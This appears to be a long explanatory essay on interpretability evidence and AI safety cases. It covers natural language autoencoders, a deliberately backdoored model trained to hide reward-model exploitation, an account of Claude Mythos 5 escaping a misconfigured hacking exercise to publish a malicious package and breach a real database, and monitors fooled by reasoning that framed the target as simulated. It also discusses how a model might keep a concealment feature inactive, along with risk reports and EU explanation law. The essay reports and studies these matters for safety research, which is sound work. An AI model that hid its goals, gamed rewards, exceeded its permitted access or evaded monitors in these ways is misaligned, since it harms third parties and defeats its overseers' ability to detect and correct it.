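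An outside review, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic underestimated that model's awareness of tests. It also objects that the models used as evaluators came largely from the same family, so their agreement could reflect shared assumptions. The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 discusses a related problem exposed by that summer's incidents, in which models reasoned their way to a convenient conclusion. Newer models still sometimes did this, though much less often than older ones.

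### Turning activations into text

To suppress a suspicion, researchers first have to guess which vectors represent it. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, doesn't need such a guess, because it describes an activation in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives the list of activations *h* for one token and writes a description *z* of a few paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, sees only *z* and tries to rebuild the activations. If its attempt is *ĥ*, training minimises

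*L = average of |h − ĥ|²*.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

*FVE = 1 − L ÷ (average of |h − h̄|²)*,

where *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 0 means that the descriptions are no more useful than always guessing the average, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Untrained copies wrote nonsense, so the researchers first had both practise on summaries of text by another Claude model, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

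### Why good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description

The training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, and a description can help without being true or even readable. For example, the two copies could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

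But the ordinary meaning of the verbaliser's explanation can be false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The wrong name was close to the subject, so it probably still helped the reconstructor. This is another case of several explanations passing the same test, since a true description and a nearly true one can lead to almost the same activations. Because the verbaliser is a full language model, it could also add inferences that the activations don't contain.

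False claims about the input stayed about as common throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Broad themes were right more often than specific details, as were claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens compared with isolated ones. Deleting true claims usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to check a single claim. All these checks concern the text the model had read, so they can't verify a description's claim that the model suspects a test.

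Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treated the descriptions as hypotheses and tested them by other means. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, with a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, which might look like deception. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 beforehand, and signs of deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer. An attribution graph, which estimates how features influence an output, also showed that the earlier answer influenced the output more than the tool's answer did. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

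The researchers also steered the model by editing the text descriptions of its activations. In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number while the instructions stated that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and used the difference as a steering vector. This vector produced odd answers more often than a random vector did. So the description had captured something that influenced the choice, although the original behaviour was fragile and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

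### Measuring unspoken suspicion

No one can observe directly whether a model suspects a test, but researchers can change how likely it is to do so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted the response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. They then tried three comparisons:

- Descriptions revealed awareness in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own words. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, the rate is 26% on a popular set of coding problems and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users.
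- Steering towards test awareness raised the measured rate on six evaluations, and steering away lowered it.
- Rewriting prompts to look more realistic never raised the rate on any of 11 evaluations and often lowered it, though some of the differences were within the noise.

The second comparison helps the Sonnet 4.5 argument by showing that similar vectors in a later model change something that a separate tool also identifies as suspicion. The vectors may change other things too, so the bundling explanation is still possible.

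The rates are useful only for comparison. Flagging 26% of a model's responses doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 26% of the time. If the descriptions were independent, a 26% rate would require about 0.6% of them to mention a test, and sampling 100 tokens instead of 50 would raise the rate to 45%. The method can also miss suspicion. On a test that tempted the model to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed awareness less often than the model's own words did.

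### Looking for a hidden goal

Auditors looking for hidden goals try to explain why a model behaves oddly in many unrelated ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately corrupted. Those researchers included invented documents in its training data about a supposed Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For instance, it put chocolate in recipes because reward models supposedly gave such recipes higher scores.

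To succeed, an auditor has to discover that the model knows it is exploiting errors in reward models; cataloguing its odd habits isn't enough. This affects the repair, because a developer who saw 47 separate bad habits might remove them one at a time and leave a model that still wanted to please reward models and knew of five more ways to do it.

The auditors were AI agents that could question the model and use tools. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, while those without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA helped agents connect an odd habit to the motive, but it didn't help them find significantly more of the habits. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, ordinary searching worked well and the NLA added nothing.

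A success rate of 15% is impressive compared with 3%, but an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence of innocence. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden goal, and the method finds 15% of such goals and never raises a false alarm. After one unsuccessful audit, the probability is

(0.1 × 0.85) ÷ (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9) = 8.6%.

Repeating the audit helps only if the attempts don't all miss the same thing. In this case they could have all missed the same thing, because an NLA trained on a later layer revealed individual biases but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

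A model can also know something without acting on it. The verbaliser started as a copy of the corrupted model, so its weights contained traces of the invented study. Its mention of the study was good evidence that the model had learned about it, but weaker evidence that this knowledge caused a particular recipe to include chocolate. To establish the causal link, an investigator would have to intervene on the knowledge and see whether the chocolate disappeared.

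### Why Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems

In 2026 several Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The exercises were supposed to run without internet access, but someone had misconfigured them. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 had the task of retrieving a secret from a fictional company. It reached the internet and published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

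Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic accepted that this belief was the reason for the attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, withdraws that account because it relied too much on the model's own words. The investigators reran the model from points in the original transcript, often after editing what it had seen. Their results are relevant to four possible explanations.

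| Explanation | What it predicts | What the investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Signs that the systems are real should reduce attacks | Such signs raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs either way |
| Biased reading of evidence | The model should judge the same evidence differently without the history | Fresh copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems, while the original reasoning clearly did so for 1% |
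| Momentum | A reminder of the task's limits should lose force as the model continues | The model stopped in 90% of runs right after a reminder, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier |
| Concealed knowledge | Internal activity should show that the model knew the truth | NLA descriptions indicated a real environment in 19% of the 234 actions where the model wrote that it was simulated |

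The first row is strong evidence that the model didn't simply make an honest mistake. A model that attacked only because it thought nobody could get hurt should have hesitated once it admitted that the target might be real. But when the investigators added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it. Its belief did affect what it did, but it seems to have needed near certainty that the systems were real before it would stop.

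The evidence for the last row is much weaker. NLA descriptions can be false, and a second tool gave only a slight sign of hidden doubt. Some NLA descriptions also presented the model as building a justification for continuing, but the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so those words may just describe that text.

The model's answers to direct questions were no more reliable. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when told that operators wouldn't read the reply. When it admitted some risk and the investigators asked why it was carrying on, it took back the admission 56% of the time. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and left open whether its stated belief was sincere.

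### When the cause has to be singled out

A developer who wants to repair a model sometimes needs to know exactly which belief led it to act. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target in its exercise. Unlike Mythos 5, it wrote plainly that the company was real, but it assumed that the exercise gave it permission. Adding a record that showed an established business only reduced the share of runs in which it acted against the company from 69% to 67%. A notice forbidding access cut this to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Training Opus 4.7 to recognise real systems would therefore not have addressed the problem.

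Faulty training data may need an equally specific diagnosis. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian, and even before the message mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language, and they then found such examples. These examples supported the explanation much better than more NLA descriptions could have, and they gave the developer specific data to remove. Nobody had to identify the components that stored the mistaken idea about the user.

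Anthropic looked for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but couldn't identify a single root cause. Mild forms appeared in 3.4% of training episodes early on and 2.0% later, so training didn't obviously reward them. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that a website was simulated, which was true in training.

The company still found a partial remedy. Some training tasks are deliberately impossible and reward the model for accepting failure. The company had left early versions of these tasks out of the final Mythos 5's training, which it now considers a mistake. When it trained another copy from a midway checkpoint with a broader set of such tasks, the average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The result doesn't show what caused the bias. It also comes from simulated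 scenarios, where a model is right to conclude that its surroundings are fake.

To call an act deliberate, investigators have to establish what the model believed when it acted and whether that belief guided the act. Knowing how to prevent the act isn't enough, because the same attack could come from self-deception or from knowing pretence. Agreeing that the model was reckless doesn't settle which it was. Anthropic's researchers disagreed at times about what it means for a model to hold a belief, so even perfect evidence about the activations might not settle the question.

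Many precautions can be taken without knowing whether the model sincerely believed it was in a simulation. Either way, test environments need proper isolation, and the monitors that review a model's activity need to work. One monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the talk of a simulation made them seem permissible. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

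## Arguing in a safety case that a model is safe

A safety case argues that a model will not do something dangerous in future, whereas an investigation explains something the model has already done. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for regulators for decades. One of the hardest conclusions to support about an AI model is that it has no hidden intention to cause harm, because the developer has to show that something is absent from the network.

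### From the top claim to the evidence

A safety case starts with a top claim, which specifies a system, a use and an outcome that must not happen. The developer splits this claim into sub-claims that together imply it, and keeps splitting those until evidence can support each one directly. A critic can then dispute the evidence, or describe a situation in which all the sub-claims are true but the top claim is false.

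In this structure, doubts about separate sub-claims accumulate. If a top claim needs five independent sub-claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Having two separate arguments for one sub-claim reduces the doubt about it. If each argument has a 5% chance of failing and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.25%.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments that advanced AI is safe into four kinds. The argument from inability is that a model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The argument from control (meaning oversight, not acting on a model's internals) is that safeguards would stop it. The argument from trustworthiness is that the model wouldn't cause a catastrophe even though it could, and the argument from deference relies on AI advisers that have earned credibility.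 Inability was the simplest argument for the models that existed in 2024. Interpretability matters most for trustworthiness, because a model that means no harm and one that is waiting for an opportunity to cause it can behave identically in every test.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, suggested that developers of much more capable models might have to use mechanistic methods to show that catastrophic behaviour was unlikely. It called such methods unsolved research problems. A year later, Roger Grosse of Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. ASL-4 is a level on the company's risk scale for models that might, for example, enable catastrophic misuse or replicate autonomously. One sketch relied on mechanistic interpretability, another relied on control, and the third examined whether training could have given the model an incentive to sabotage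 its developer. Grosse offered them as hypothetical examples for comment and acknowledged that none fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

In a safety case, interpretability can support the results of another test, for instance by showing that a model's good behaviour didn't depend on suspecting it was being tested. It can also provide evidence that a dangerous mechanism is absent, or help prove a limit on behaviour, such as a maximum error rate.

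### A case that a model has no hidden intentions

Suppose a developer wants to use a model as an agent in safety research and claims that the model isn't hiding an intention to sabotage that research. The hypothetical safety case below has five steps. For each step, the table gives one rival explanation under which the step would still hold and one under which it would fail.

| Step | Evidence | The step survives if | The step fails if |
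|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model behaves well in tests | No sabotage in 2,000 trial tasks | It behaved well for any reason at all | The graders missed some sabotage |
| 2. It would behave as well without suspecting a test | No change after steering against that suspicion | The suspicion sits in different components than the developer thinks, but steering still removes it | Steering removed only part of the suspicion |
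| 3. It wasn't hiding a plan by the known route | A "concealment" feature, active in models trained to hide plans, stayed inactive | A different algorithm drives the feature | The feature responds to written talk of secrecy, not to hidden plans |
| 4. It has no other way to hide a plan | A search of a simplified copy of the network found none | Two circuits fit the known route equally well | The original has a second route that the copy lacks |
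| 5. Real use will bring out nothing new | The trial tasks came from past research work | All remaining explanations predict the same behaviour in real use | A situation that never arose in past work triggers the plan |

Rival explanations that leave a step of the argument valid differ on how the network does something. Most of those that invalidate a step place a dangerous process where the developer hasn't looked. The developer can therefore leave many explanations open, but must rule out every one in which the model hides a plan in a way the tests would miss. Step 4 explicitly requires this coverage. Without it, the model could pass the tests in steps 1 to 3 and still be dangerous.

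Step 3 is also weak because a model might learn to keep a plan from activating the feature that researchers watch. A commenter on Grosse's sketches proposed testing this by asking a model to write a travel guide to San Francisco while minimizing the activation of a Golden Gate Bridge feature, like the one Anthropic found in one of its models in 2024. If the model succeeds, an inactive concealment feature is poor evidence that it has nothing to conceal. Failure would strengthen that evidence, but only for models of about the same ability.

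### Why absence is harder to show than presence

Write *D(m, x) = 1* if mechanism *m* produces deception on input *x*, and 0 if it doesn't. The two possible findings are

presence: *D(m, x) = 1* for some *m* and some *x*

absence: *D(m, x) = 0* for every *m* and every *x*.

Researchers can show that a network contains a harmful mechanism by finding one, even if they understand almost nothing else about the network. A claim that it contains none has to hold for every part of the network and every input it could receive. A search that finds nothing supports that claim only to the extent that it would have found a mechanism if one existed. For example, finding nothing with the audits that usually missed a corrupted Claude model's hidden motive would be weak evidence.

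Developers can measure how good a search is by planting mechanisms in a model and counting how many the search finds. If researchers who don't know what was planted find 57 out of 60, the search catches 95% of planted mechanisms. The safety case then needs another sub-claim, that a mechanism which arose in ordinary training would be as easy to find as a planted one. This is doubtful because developers usually train in a planted mechanism quickly and for a single purpose, which may leave an unusually clear trace, as MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected of their sleeper agents.

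### What a simplified stand-in leaves out

Researchers often search a stand-in for the model because the original is too hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues did this when they traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Barez and colleagues warn that finding no deception circuit in a stand-in doesn't show that the original has none.

The difficulty arises only in showing that a circuit is absent. Lindsey and colleagues could test a circuit they had found by switching off its features in Claude itself, but a researcher who has found no circuit can't use this test to check that none exists.

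The stand-in also lacks some of the original's computation. Lindsey and colleagues added the difference between the two back as an error term so that the stand-in would give the same output as Claude on a particular prompt. This term can carry information that affects the answer, but it has no interpretation. A circuit may appear to begin at an error term because its earlier steps are in the unexplained computation.

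A good average score doesn't rule out a rare mechanism in what the stand-in leaves unexplained. Suppose a stand-in explains 80% of the variance in a model's activations but misses everything that happens on the one token in 100,000 where a hidden mechanism operates. If activations on those tokens vary about as much as on others, they account for 0.001% of the total variance, which is 1/20,000 of the unexplained 20%. Explaining them perfectly would raise the score only from 80% to 80.001%.

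Developers might collect cases in which sabotage would do serious harm, delete the error terms (the part the explanation leaves out), and see whether the model acts differently. If it doesn't, the unexplained part probably isn't determining what the model does in those cases. But deleting a fifth of the variance may disrupt the model so badly that developers can't learn anything from the comparison, and a good result would apply only to the cases they collected.

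Unfamiliar inputs cause a similar problem. Developers train a stand-in to imitate the model on a particular body of text, and it may imitate the model poorly on other inputs. Training does little to give the stand-in features for a process that the text rarely triggers, so it is especially likely to lack a plan that the model would carry out only in an unprecedented situation.

### Proofs that an explanation makes shorter

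A proof can cover every input in a stated set, including untested ones. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove minimum levels of accuracy. Each transformer had to give the largest number in a list. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the transformer on every list would also prove its accuracy, but that proof is long, and a language model has far too many possible inputs to check this way.

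An explanation suggests a shorter route. Suppose that one part of the network pays most attention to the largest number, and another part copies whatever the network attends to into the answer. A researcher could examine the weights and establish three limits for some group of lists. (The figures here are invented.)

1. The largest number receives at least 90% of the attention.
2. Full attention to the largest number would put its score at least 10 points ahead of any other answer.
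3. Full attention to other numbers would put a wrong answer at most 20 points ahead.

The right answer then leads by at least

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 points,

so the network is correct on every list in the group. To establish the limits, the researcher needs to check only how a few numbers interact at a time. There are 64³, or 262,144, ordered triples, one sixty-fourth of the number of complete lists.

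This argument doesn't require the explanation to be the only one that fits. The explanation suggests which quantities to calculate, but the limits come from the actual weights. If the researcher had wrongly thought that the network attends to the smallest number, the calculation would have produced a guarantee that was true but too low to be useful, perhaps zero. If two rival explanations each led to a good bound, both proofs would be valid.

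Understanding the mechanism still matters in practice, because a poor explanation rarely leads to a useful bound. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks trained from different random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

Research on group operations supports the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues proposed a broader explanation of networks trained on these operations and used it to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. For networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects, the proof ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone. A compact proof is therefore a good test of an explanation, although passing it doesn't show that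 the explanation is unique.

The main obstacle to larger proofs is what Gross and colleagues call structureless error. An explanation replaces a messy table of weights with a simple pattern plus small leftovers. Since the leftovers have no pattern, the proof has to assume that they all push towards the wrong answer. If there are 100 of them, each worth 0.01, the worst case is

100 × 0.01 = 1,

whereas independent errors in random directions would typically add up to about

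√100 × 0.01 = 0.1.

The proof must therefore allow for ten times the likely error, and this allowance grows as the errors pass through more layers. The Alignment Research Center's heuristic explanations avoid the allowance by assuming that such errors mostly cancel, but they give only an estimate, with no guarantee.

A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) separates verification, which justifies the claim that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification and the system meet people's needs. "Gives the largest number" is easy to specify, but nobody has a formula for "hides no dangerous intentions". A developer would have to choose something narrower, such as the probability that a coding agent issues a command to disable its monitor. A proof about that probability would still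 leave open whether the agent could do harm with other commands.

### Amodei and Nanda on how far to rely on interpretability

The best-known case for relying on interpretability is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He hoped that developers would eventually be able to give a model the equivalent of a brain scan, with a high probability of finding tendencies to deceive or seek power. The essay set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

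Amodei's argument depends on keeping interpretability checks separate from training. Ordinary training rewards a model for appearing to behave well, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do unobserved. Interpretability could serve as an independent check, which is why Amodei warned developers to be very hesitant about training a model on the results. If they penalise a model whenever a deception feature is active, they may get a model that deceives without activating that feature.

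Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in May 2025 that interpretability won't reliably find deception in superintelligent systems. Nanda had previously believed that it offered a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Nanda accepts that a deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear, and that faking its internal processes seems much harder, but argues that researchers who make this case tend to judge behavioural tests strictly and overlook equally deep problems with interpretability. Networks pack many concepts into overlapping patterns, and the best available tools have errors even when a model isn't trying to hide anything. More generally, Nanda doubts that anyone can be very confident about a complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations.

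Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Suppose each available test misses 20% of deceptive models. If the tests fail independently, four of them together miss 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, which is still above the 0.1% limit. A fifth test would reduce that to about 0.03%. If the tests all miss the same models, adding more doesn't help. Nanda therefore values interpretability mainly as a source of evidence whose mistakes differ from those of other methods. The other methods include reading a model's written reasoning, editing that reasoning so that the model proceeds as if it had ruled out being tested, and checking whether many copies of the model answer the same question consistently.

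Amodei and Nanda disagree less than they seem to. Amodei didn't claim that interpretability was the only reliable way to find deception, and Nanda expects it to improve safeguards, particularly for systems short of superintelligence. Both want evidence that is independent of other tests. They differ over how reliable the tools can become, though Nanda accepts that a breakthrough, perhaps by AI researchers, could change the answer. So far the evidence favours Nanda. In December 2026, just before Amodei's target year, Anthropic's interpretability team didn't consider its best monitoring tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. A developer writing a safety case now could use interpretability to strengthen step 2 or 3 of the invented example, but couldn't base step 4 on it.

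### The arguments Anthropic has published

Anthropic's published cases use interpretability in this limited way. In a pilot for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's (2025) three main claims were that the model was unreliable on highly complex tasks, was weak at deception on complex tasks, and lacked consistent dangerous goals. After each claim, the company considered whether the model could have distorted the evidence through deception.

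The analysis described in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report covering nine pathways to catastrophic harm. Bowman found that the traditional division into arguments from capability, alignment and control didn't work well for current models, which can already do quite frightening things if nobody monitors them.

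In a risk report produced by early 2026, Anthropic claimed that the model couldn't undermine the alignment assessment, the set of tests for dangerous goals. Anthropic gave seven lines of support for this claim, including the realism of the tests, the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, and "exploratory interpretability investigations". The interpretability evidence helped to show that the assessment was trustworthy, and didn't have to establish that a dangerous mechanism was absent.

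Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its case in more detail. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal system called Model 2. The company divides the main risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears across a broad range of inputs, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each type, it multiplies three quantities:

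risk = probability × expected harm × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Eight claims support the conclusion that the total is low, and none of them is about which algorithm a model runs. Anthropic is more confident in some than in others. It calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", but says only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate the harm if such misalignment exists.

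The most important claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without being caught. As evidence, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes tests showing that the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising actions and choosing the right moment to act. A model with strong covert capabilities might do badly on these tests on purpose. Mowshowitz is somewhat reassured by natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations and can reveal that it suspects a test even when it doesn't say so.

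Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of the others fail too. That complicates the multiplication. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the models lack covert capabilities. In that case, the probability of misalignment is 5% and safeguards fail to prevent 10% of the harm. If the models do have covert capabilities, both figures are 50%. Someone who averaged each figure separately would get 9.5% and 14%, and multiply them to get 1.3%. The correct average is

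0.9 × 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 2.95%,

more than twice as high. These numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever one hidden fact would make both misalignment more likely and safeguards weaker. Most of the 2.95% comes from the one-in-ten chance that the main claim is wrong.

Anthropic's definition of misalignment could also cover computations that no current test can find. According to Mowshowitz, a computation counts as misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person with full understanding would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution. Full understanding might require interpretability tools that don't exist yet. The definition is sensible, since a model could plan something harmful and still give an innocent answer. But it means the developer is claiming the absence of computations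 it might be unable to detect.

Mowshowitz broadly agrees that the risk is low but considers several of the arguments weak. Anthropic worries less about misalignment that depends on context than about pervasive misalignment, but the context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, which no test can reproduce with certainty. Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem, because it overlooked its models' unintended internet access during hacking exercises until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

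Another objection concerns the list of eight pathways to catastrophe, which range from holding back effort on safety research to undermining decisions in major governments. Anthropic argues that each pathway is unlikely or that safeguards would mitigate it. Mowshowitz replies that this would be good evidence about unlisted dangers only if the company hadn't prepared specifically for those eight. Amodei's warning about training on interpretability results rests on the same principle, that evidence is weaker once the developer has optimised for it.

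### METR's reviews

METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of AI systems, has reviewed several of these cases. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low, partly because the models had limited capabilities, but warned that misaligned reasoning could go unseen. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, METR questioned how sensitive the alignment assessment was and suspected that the model had undesirable behaviours that the tests hadn't found.

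The latest review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), covers the August case. The reviewers' best guess is that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They base this mainly on their view that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on the safeguards and alignment training.

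They were much more critical of the argument than of its conclusion. They called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples the company withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. For the Opus 4.6 review, METR had also received other materials. Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the text, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

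In Clymer and colleagues' terms, METR accepted an argument from inability and doubted the arguments from control and trustworthiness. An argument from inability doesn't depend on a mechanistic explanation, so METR's main reason for accepting the conclusion would hold even if every interpretability finding in Anthropic's case were wrong. But it will no longer hold once models become capable enough, and the developer would then need the arguments that METR found inadequate.

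Even now, an argument from inability assumes that the tests measured the models' full abilities. Interpretability could help to check this by looking for signs that a model had the right answer internally but withheld it. Such signs would defeat the argument even if no one could explain how the model withheld the answer. Finding none wouldn't prove the assumption, because the model might have held back in a way that the researchers couldn't recognise.

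## Giving people grounds to trust a model

Reviewers of a safety case can question the developers who wrote it and check some of the evidence, but most people who have to decide whether to trust a model can do neither. For example, an applicant turned down by a bank's software gets an explanation that somebody else chose and usually can't test it.

Trust can mean a feeling, a readiness to rely on a system. That trust is warranted when it tracks whether the system deserves it, so that the person would rely on the system less if it were less reliable. An explanation can strengthen the feeling without making it any more warranted. Suppose a user knows that an assistant's answers are right 80% of the time. If convincing explanations accompany 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, seeing one should raise the user's confidence to

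(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 92%.

If they accompany 90% of both, the user's confidence should stay at 80%, however good the explanation sounds.

### Relying on an answer

Users rarely need to know a model's mechanism to decide whether to rely on its answer. A doctor who knows that a model misreads 4% of a certain kind of scan can act on that figure whichever circuit the model uses. The mechanism matters when the model may have used something irrelevant, such as a hospital's label in the corner of the image. If the model used the label according to one explanation and the tumour according to another, the doctor should act differently depending on which explanation is true.

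Data scientists already face such conflicts. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied methods that score how much each input, such as a person's age or income, contributed to a prediction. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. One interviewee described a loan denial where one explanation counted a bankruptcy towards the denial and another counted it against the denial. The interviewee would have trusted the prediction under the first explanation but not the second.

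The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One of their measures was the share of the *k* most important inputs that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-*k* lists) ÷ *k*.

A stricter measure also required each input to have the same rank in both lists. For a model that sorted news sentences by topic, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on it. For a neural network that predicted the risk scores of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes produced negatively correlated rankings of the inputs.

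In the last part of the study, 25 researchers and engineers said which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. They often chose the method with the better theory or the more recent paper (33%), or the explanation that better matched their intuition (32%). The second habit is worrying because people learn little about a model from an explanation they chose for agreeing with them. Of the fourteen participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven had personal rules of thumb for choosing, five had no way to choose, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more accurate. The sample is small, and the methods are older and cruder than circuit tracing.

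Some evidence also suggests that explanations can make users less careful. Krishna and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, which found that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes.

### Contesting a decision

Someone who wants to challenge a decision needs to know what would have changed it, and whether any of those things was an unlawful or mistaken reason. *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation then has to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the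 procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't require it to explain the system's internal mechanism.

It is unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right to an explanation before 2 December 2027. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published on EUR-Lex in July 2026, postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems that were in use before the postponed date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. On a plain reading, a bank could therefore keep using an old credit model for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86.

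Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, provides one for automated decisions. A legal commentary from AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect for this reason. The GDPR right has also been better tested. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result, and held that just handing over an algorithm isn't enough. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the credit company would also have to explain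 any difference between the result it gave the customer and the one it used.

The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that merely reproduces the decision. It isn't clear whether courts will read the same requirement into Article 86. The consumer federation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under the article must let people challenge decisions effectively.

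A true explanation can still keep someone from challenging a decision. Suppose a bank lends to anyone its model scores at 50 or more. The model gives an applicant 35 points for income and would add 20 if the applicant belonged to a favoured demographic group, so the bank refuses the loan. Doubling the applicant's income would have raised the score to 70, and belonging to the favoured group would have raised it to 55. Both explanations are true, but an applicant given only the first would learn that they need a higher income, not that they have grounds for a discrimination claim. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) uses a similar example of a bank that hides discrimination by giving the explanation about income.

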